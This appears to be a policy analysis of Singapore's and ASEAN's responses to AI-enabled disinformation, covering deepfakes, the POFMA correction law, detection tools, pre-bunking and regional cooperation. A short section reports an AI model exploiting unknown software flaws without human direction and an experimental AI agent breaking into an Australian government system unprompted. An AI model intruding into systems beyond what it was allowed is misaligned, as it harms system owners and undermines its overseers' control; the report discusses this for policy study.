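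CENS has focused mostly on more capable attackers. Its analysts wrote about cyber deterrence in 2018 and ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) in 2021. In a July 2024 commentary for RSIS, Ang described how hacking and deepfakes can reinforce each other. His co-author was Muhammad Faizal of the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies, another RSIS centre.

Ang and Faizal's main example is from the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when attackers hacked a Ukrainian news website and posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky appearing to tell his soldiers to surrender. The hack gave the video a source that readers already trusted, unlike a new social media account, and the video let the attackers do more with the website than deface it or shut it down. Attacks on infrastructure could make such a fake more effective, because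 people who lose their phone connection have fewer ways to check a rumour. Ang and Faizal list telecommunications, electricity and air-raid alerts among Russia's alleged targets.

The Zelensky video is the only one of Ang and Faizal's cases that clearly combines a deepfake with a hack. In 2024, a fake recording of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, ordering his forces to respond to Chinese attacks in the South China Sea spread on social media without a hack. During the war between Israel and Hamas, hackers put false news of Israeli defeats on digital billboards, but the commentary does not mention a deepfake. Ang and Faizal do not suggest that AI helped with any of the break-ins. The Zelensky video was removed after others had debunked it, and they do not report that any soldier obeyed it.

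For Singapore, they worry most about 2024 deepfakes of Lee Hsien Loong commenting on international relations. Foreigners who do not know him well could mistake the comments for government policy. This is consistent with Clint Watts's remark at the 2025 DRUMS workshop that familiarity protects people from fakes. A fake could therefore do harm abroad even if few Singaporeans believed it.

### Partners, pacts and the problem of blame

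Ang and Faizal argue that Southeast Asian states are too small to deal with such attacks alone. Ukraine had help from the US Cyber Command and from firms such as Microsoft, and it had built those relationships over many years. In ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, civilian bodies handle cooperation with technology companies on cyber security, so they want defence ministries to develop their own ties with industry. This is reasonable, because private companies own most essential computer systems and a ministry that first contacts them during an attack will lose time. But firms had strong reasons to help Ukraine in a major war, and Ang and Faizal do not explain why firms would do as much for a small state in a less clear-cut dispute.

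The other proposal is for agreements like the one China and Russia signed in 2015, in which each promised not to attack the other in cyberspace. Such a pact could help because it is often hard to tell who is behind an attack. A third country could hack one ASEAN member and make it look like the work of a neighbour, hoping the two would quarrel. Officials who already talk regularly would be more likely to spot the deception.

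The same difficulty weakens the pact, since a state that can hide its part in an attack can also break its promise without being caught, and outsiders would not be bound by the pact at all. Ang and Faizal have their own doubts, noting that ASEAN is not an alliance and that its members, unlike China and Russia, are neither rival great powers nor leading cyber powers. The pact may therefore be out of reach, so they propose instead that defence officials keep in regular contact through ACICE and its yearly symposium. Their commentary probably favours the symposium somewhat, since it appeared the day before the 2024 event opened and RSIS helps to organise it. CENS returned to the subject of ASEAN cooperation that September.

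The 2025 border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia strengthens the case for such contacts. Deepfakes circulated while the two members fought, and outsiders could easily have added their own.

### What has changed since 2024

In the 2024 commentary's account of the Zelensky operation, people did the hacking and used AI to make the fake video. An attacker repeating the operation could now use AI for the hacking too. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction.

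In May, Singapore's MDDI told Parliament that AI-enabled cyber risk was "an amplification of an existing systemic risk", not a wholly new category. Byman and Subrahmanian say something similar about terrorism, but a terrorist still has to act in the physical world, where AI gives limited help, whereas software can carry out most of a cyber attack. A larger number of familiar attacks can also do damage that a few could not, if defenders cannot fix flaws as fast as attackers find them.

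In July 2025 the Singapore government disclosed that a skilled and persistent hacking group that researchers call UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. The group targeted the telecommunications sector, and several agencies worked together to defend it, according to *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). Telecommunications is one of the sectors that Ang and Faizal had pointed to in Ukraine.

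A newer problem is that AI agents can break into systems without anyone having ordered an attack. In June 2026 an agent hacked an Australian government system, and at least three members of Singapore's parliament later asked how their own government was managing the risk, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). The head of Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), described it as an experimental agent that had accessed non-public information. Incidents like this worsen the problem of blame that Ang and Faizal describe. A non-aggression pact is based on the assumption that a government decides whether to attack. If an agent breaks into a neighbour's network by itself, the neighbour may mistake this for a deliberate attack. Regular contact between officials would still help, since one side could quickly explain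 what had happened.

Singapore has responded mainly by bringing companies and officials together, sector by sector. The central bank and the banking industry formed a task force that began work in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore sets up AI taskforce to bolster financial sector against cyber threats* (2026). On 14 October, IMDA announced the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce for telecommunications and media. It has more than 20 members from those industries, cyber security and AI, and will work on responding faster, strengthening critical systems and sharing intelligence about new attack methods, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) reported on 13 October that the government would also use AI for defence.

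Ang and Faizal's advice to work with industry therefore looks better in hindsight than their idea of a pact, although they wanted the region's defence ministries to cooperate and these task forces are national and civilian. The October task force's remit includes the media, the kind of organisation that the Zelensky attackers used. But the tasks that AsiaOne lists all concern protecting systems and responding to intrusions, and none covers what a broadcaster should do if hackers publish a convincing fake on its website. The task force expects to publish its guidelines in the first half of 2027.

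## What remedies does CENS propose, and do they work?

CENS analysts back four kinds of remedy for AI-enabled disinformation: laws that force corrections, software that finds harmful content, efforts to make the public harder to deceive, and closer cooperation among Southeast Asian defence ministries. CENS gathered its own data only for the first, by surveying what people think of the law. The case for the other three depends on reasoning, other countries' experience and tools that researchers are still developing.

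### Correcting falsehoods by law

POFMA, in force since October 2019, lets a minister order a correction when someone has published a false statement of fact and the minister thinks a correction is in the public interest. The original post normally stays online with a notice beside it. The minister can also issue stronger orders to take material down or block access to it. The recipient can appeal to the minister and then to the High Court, but must comply in the meantime.

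Ang and Zhang (2024), in *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?*, argue that the law works. They contrast it with British law, under which the authorities had trouble proving that people who spread falsehoods during the summer 2024 riots knew they were false. A POFMA correction needs no such proof, so it can also apply to someone who shared a deepfake in good faith.

Ang and Zhang conclude that POFMA is "fit for purpose", based on a 2023 CENS survey with 1,004 responses. Over half of the respondents agreed that the law was effective in preventing the spread of falsehoods, and slightly more than a third agreed that it stopped people creating them. CENS also showed respondents ten cases, and in each case more than 80 per cent believed the official clarification over the original post.

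To test that conclusion, a researcher would have to compare how far similar posts travel with and without a correction. Survey respondents can say whether they think POFMA slows a falsehood, but they can't know whether it does. The result on belief is more useful, although a claim is easier to judge when a survey shows it with its correction than when someone sees it alone on WeChat. Ang and Zhang do not say how CENS recruited the respondents, and the full study was still unpublished when they wrote. CENS researchers presented it at the DRUMS workshop a month later, according to RSIS.

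The POFMA office also issues few orders. By 30 June 2024 it had handled 66 cases and issued 114 correction directions, or about two a month. That pace may be enough for individual dangerous rumours, such as those during the pandemic, when the government used the law most, but it is too slow to counter an operator who can make hundreds of videos for a few hundred dollars.

The law may also not cover many of those videos. Ang wrote in his February 2026 article, republished by RSIS, that the Mandarin videos were misleading but "not explicitly illegal", and so not subject to regulation. Days later MDDI (2026) told Parliament that POFMA let the government correct AI-generated falsehoods and counter coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Both statements can be true if much of the material is insinuation, such as the title "Singapore is starting to bleed", which gives a minister less to correct than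 a report of an invented meeting would.

### The free-speech objection

Ang and Zhang acknowledge that critics have seen POFMA from the start as a way to curb free speech and independent thought. They link to Human Rights Watch, which made that argument in 2021, and to an article in East Asia Forum, a policy website. They answer that the government used the law most often against posts that could have caused panic or hindered public health measures during the pandemic. This shows that the law has a defensible use, but the objection is mainly about the other cases, and Ang and Zhang do not break down the 66 cases by subject.

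East Asia Forum had itself been a target of the law, but in September 2023 the government withdrew a correction direction and a blocking order against the site. The Online Citizen's *Is the withdrawal of access blocking direction of East Asia Forum* (2023) argued that the reversal showed selective enforcement, with foreign outlets treated differently from local ones. The Online Citizen, a Singapore news site, has also been a target of the law. In June 2026 MDDI announced that it would designate the outlet's alternate website a "Declared Online Location" for repeatedly spreading falsehoods, according to CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026). The designation requires a site to warn its visitors and bars its operator from profiting from it.

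The first trial over a contested charge of defying a correction direction began in October 2026, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026). Annamalai, who campaigns against the death penalty, had published an article explaining why she would not comply. Her case concerns a citizen's dispute with the state over the state's own policy, not deepfakes or foreign networks. The free-speech objection is strongest in such disputes.

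The government replies that it regulates narrowly. Sim Ann, senior minister of state for home affairs, told a public forum in June 2026 that Singapore concentrates on matters of national and public interest and accepts that people see many things subjectively (Tan, 2026, *S'pore takes targeted approach to online regulation*). She said the problem arises when people contest a statement of fact and nobody validates it. In principle, this approach protects opinions. But under POFMA a minister decides what is a fact before any court does, even when the claim is about the government.

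### Where Singapore's other laws apply

POFMA is one of many laws. According to RSIS, Chew Han Ei of the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, proposed at DRUMS 2025 sorting them by where they intervene: the sender, the message, the channel or the receiver. The RSIS summary gives one example for each point, and POFMA, the Broadcasting Act and a 2024 election law also fit the scheme.

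| Point of intervention | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act | lets the authorities issue directions against hostile actors and their accounts |
| Message | POFMA | lets ministers order corrections or removals |
| Message | Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 | bans deepfakes that misrepresent election candidates |
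| Message | Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill | makes clear that obscene material includes deepfakes |
| Channel | Online Criminal Harms Act | makes platforms and internet providers restrict access to criminal content, such as scam sites |
| Channel | Broadcasting Act | lets the media regulator have egregious content disabled for users in Singapore |
| Receiver | Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | gives victims of serious online harm a body to complain to |

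The two laws in the table with specific rules on deepfakes are narrow, since one protects election candidates and the other deals with obscenity. A deepfake of the foreign minister released between elections would fall under POFMA, or under the foreign interference law if someone abroad had organised it. It is also hard to tell whether the election law worked, since Carol Soon's survey about the 2025 election could not isolate its effect.

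Most of these powers apply only after harmful material has appeared. Neo Kok Beng, a nominated member of parliament, asked in July 2026 whether the government's approach was too reactive. Goh Pei Ming, the minister of state for home affairs, replied that the authorities had various measures, including "going upstream", but Hamzah reports no details of what that would involve. In September another member, Gabriel Lam, asked about fabricated satellite images and about exercises using AI-generated pictures of false incidents in Singapore. MDDI (2026) answered that POFMA "may apply" to AI-generated images. It added that the government keeps its emergency plans up to date, but did not say whether any such exercise had taken place.

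### Finding fakes with AI

Software could help with the volume of material, because it can sift far more than a ministry can. RSIS set out the main methods in its announcement of a roundtable with Preslav Nakov, Siwei Lyu and Kokil Jaidka. The announcement is undated, but it must be later than November 2024, because it gives Jaidka a more senior title than she held then.

Language analysis, Nakov's field, can match a new post against known propaganda or false claims, and a related technique scores how angry or fearful the wording is. Network analysis examines how accounts behave, such as whether they post the same material at the same time. Media forensics checks pictures and sound for traces of manipulation, and Lyu created DeepFake-o-Meter, an open-source platform for doing this. Jaidka studies how algorithms and social networks shape public discussion.

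All three methods have limits. Forensics cannot help when the footage is real and only the caption is false, as with the street scenes in the anti-Indian posts of June 2026. Language analysis works well on copied scripts, but according to RSIS, Samantha Bradshaw of American University warned at DRUMS 2024 that generative AI lets operators avoid copying and pasting. Network analysis suits the TikTok accounts that shared scripts, voices and audio tracks, but it is less good at showing who is behind a network. Participants at the 2025 workshop noted that AI is making state operations harder to tell from grassroots activity.

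Ang and Faizal wrote in September 2024 that the available tools were still insufficient for detecting deepfakes, and that people who have learned to distrust what they see may dismiss genuine material as fake. Neither they nor the roundtable announcement gives an error rate for any tool, and even a low rate causes problems at scale. If a detector caught 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine videos, then in a set of 100,000 videos containing 300 fakes, it would flag 270 fakes and 997 genuine videos. Someone, ideally a person who knows the language, would then have to check all 1,267.

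Memes, which usually combine a picture with a short caption, are harder still. CENS analysts Asha Hemrajani and Tan E-Reng and Usman Naseem, a computer scientist at Macquarie University in Australia, explained why in RSIS's *Deciphering the Language of Internet Memes, its Use in Disinformation* (2024). A caption that is harmless alone can become hateful above a particular image, so software that reads the words and the picture separately will miss the hateful meaning. The software also lacks the context that readers use to understand the joke. The commentary followed a seminar that Naseem gave at CENS in May 2024, described in RSIS's *Memology* (2024).

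The commentary describes four projects at Macquarie. One assesses the text and image of a post together. Another filters out a user's irrelevant past posts and searches the rest for keywords such as "depopulation" or "Bill Gates" that might point to misinformation. A third uses prompts to identify memes that attack particular groups. The last generates questions and answers about an image to produce a better text description of it, which the other detectors can use.

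The projects were still under development, and the commentary reports no results. Searching a person's history for keywords looks especially risky, because people who debunk conspiracy theories use the same words as people who believe them. Two years later, Dimitrov (2026), in *When Memes Manipulate*, still described memes as particularly challenging to analyse by computer. Hemrajani and her co-authors, one of whom works at the school that runs these projects, recommend more public support for such research.

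They name Singapore's Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety as a possible source of that support. The government had already announced the centre, and MDDI cited it in March 2026 along with the commercial and in-house detection tools that agencies use. MDDI called its overall efforts "extensive but not enough". *The Straits Times* is more cautious about automation. Jeremy Au Yong, an associate editor, told DRUMS 2025 that the newspaper does not use AI for fact-checking because outsourcing the task could erode its core values.

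### Preparing the public

Ang wants experts who understand how a story will sound to different communities, supported by multilingual language models built in Asia that flag sensational non-English content before it goes viral. He proposes this because he thinks monitoring in Singapore is too English-centred. But plenty of honest political speech is sensational, so a flag could only be a reason for someone to look more closely.

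Jaidka's findings, presented at DRUMS 2024, suggest why the choice of model matters. She compared ChatGPT with Google News as sources of local political news. For Singapore, 2 of 23 Google News results were relevant, compared with none of ChatGPT's 23. For Indonesia, 66 of 184 Google News results were relevant, compared with 31 of ChatGPT's 184. Using a chatbot improved English speakers' knowledge, but Spanish speakers who used one in Spanish became worse at detecting misinformation. The study tested chatbots as news sources, not as monitoring tools, and its Singapore sample was tiny, but it still gives reason to test any model in Malay or Tamil before relying on it.

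Ang wants trusted speakers to rebut falsehoods on the platforms where they began, such as WeChat or WhatsApp. The discussion at DRUMS 2025 gives this some support. Participants noted that labels and limits on forwarding had done little to slow sharing in chat groups, but that members can slow it by objecting to a message or ignoring the sender. Relatives and neighbours who object have more standing with the group than a ministry would.

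Ang does not say who would choose these speakers or whether anyone would pay them. If the government did so quietly and the audience found out, it would support the story about English-speaking elites that he wants to defeat. Benjamin Loh warned the same workshop against "ethical cyber troopers", people who use deceptive online tactics for a good cause, because the deception destroys trust. Checkmate, a community-led service in Singapore, avoids this problem by working openly. Users forward doubtful messages to it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and volunteers and professional fact-checkers assess them.

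Ang also proposes explaining the motives and tactics behind such videos before people see them, which specialists call pre-bunking. Summer Chen, founder of the Taiwanese organisation FactLink, said the emotional effect of a false story can outlast its debunking, which is a reason to act early. Pre-bunking also suits mass-produced videos, since one warning about a recurring storyline can cover hundreds of them. VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, similarly sorts individual fakes into broader narratives, such as the claim that Ukraine is not a real state.

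Ang reports no trial of pre-bunking in Singapore, and warnings can have side effects. Participants at DRUMS 2024 noted that fact-checking labels sometimes make readers doubt accurate material from the same source. Chew described a similar pattern in digital literacy, where trust in the digital world rises quickly as people learn the basics, then may fall among professionals, who know enough to be sceptical. He concluded that teaching people with the lowest literacy brings the largest gains, but he measured trust, which can rise without people getting better at spotting fakes.

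The government already runs public education of this kind. MDDI cited the National Library Board's S.U.R.E. programme, which teaches people to check sources, and a Ministry of Home Affairs campaign before the 2025 election that showed how influence operations elsewhere had used deepfakes. Ang's article cannot have prompted that campaign, which came first. In its March reply, MDDI did not mention monitoring in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, which would be the newest part of Ang's proposal. RSIS's *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (2025), a policy report listed under FIT, also called for public engagement after a national online survey found gaps in awareness of AI.

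### When to say nothing

Better monitoring brings more falsehoods to officials' attention, but answering all of them would publicise some that few people would otherwise have seen. At DRUMS 2025, Darius Buta of Lithuania's National Crisis Management Centre described how his country decides which to answer. Officials rate each information attack on a ten-point scale and may leave one that scores two or three unanswered, because a reply could spread the attacker's message. For serious attacks, the government sets out a common position that every organisation repeats. It did this after a plane crash in Vilnius, when a pro-Russian network falsely claimed that the aircraft was carrying ammunition for Ukraine.

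The workshop summary does not explain how officials award the points or how often they get it wrong. Judging reach is hard among people whom the officials do not normally follow, which is Ang's point about language. MDDI made a similar judgement without a published scale when it decided not to order corrections of the February videos, partly because it thought people would see through them. Official silence can also let false stories spread, as happened between official announcements during the Thai–Cambodian border conflict.

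### Cooperation in ASEAN

Ang and Faizal (2024) extend the argument to the region in *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations*, written shortly after OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to produce divisive articles about the American election. OpenAI had used Microsoft's threat reports to help trace the operation to Iran. Ang and Faizal compare generative AI to commercial drones, which gave small armed forces a form of air power they could not previously afford.

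Ang and Faizal give two reasons why Iranian articles about an American election matter to Southeast Asia. The first is that such operations could deepen divisions in the United States, alter its foreign policy and so affect Asian security. This argument depends on several steps, and at DRUMS 2024 the keynote speaker, Graham Brookie, knew of no election that generative AI had definitively swung. The second reason, which is stronger, is that operators can send the same material across any border, and states with little experience of it can learn from others.

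Ang and Faizal recommend using existing resources, such as the Malware Information Sharing Platform that ACICE runs for the region's defence ministries. On such a platform, one member can upload the technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, so that the others can block it. They also want ACICE's yearly symposium to examine AI-powered influence operations with civilian agencies and technology companies.

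Governments can share information about malware more easily than about disinformation, because they can agree that a file steals passwords but may disagree about whether a video is false, or whether it is propaganda or legitimate criticism. They would have more success exchanging evidence of behaviour, such as lists of linked accounts or repeated audio tracks. DISARM, a framework that Akin Unver of Ozyegin University presented at DRUMS 2024, offers a common way to record disinformation tactics.

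The larger obstacle is that governments are reluctant to disclose what they find, and a sharing platform can do little without those disclosures. Ang and Faizal admit that defence ministries guard threat information closely. Pieter Pandie, an Indonesian researcher, told the 2024 workshop that Southeast Asian governments often avoid disclosing interference because they fear the repercussions. He noted that Indonesian authorities had flagged disinformation without revealing whether it came from home or abroad.

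Jacobo Quintanilla of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, told DRUMS 2025 in October that ASEAN had guidance and voluntary principles but no regional norm that explicitly prohibited cross-border disinformation campaigns. RSIS published his remark in July 2026 without noting any change, though a record of a talk would not necessarily mention one. Surachanee Sriyai explained at the same event that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, does not expressly ban disinformation except in cases such as inciting war crimes or targeting protected people.

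A norm would be difficult to write. Speakers at the session summarised in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #75 Addressing Information Manipulation in Southeast Asia* supported regional cooperation but doubted that uniform rules could work across such different political systems. A broad ban on "disinformation" would give governments a new reason to silence critics abroad. A narrower promise not to use hidden networks of accounts to influence a neighbour's politics would reduce that danger, but a breach would be hard to prove.

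Quintanilla suggested two smaller steps that can be taken before a norm is agreed. His organisation has helped political parties in Thailand and Indonesia agree on voluntary codes for their use of social media. It has also set up discreet channels, some across borders, through which rivals can check a dangerous rumour with each other before reacting. The summary gives no evidence of how well either has worked. But such a channel requires less of governments than a treaty does, and six Southeast Asian countries already cooperate against child sexual abuse material, which none of them defends.
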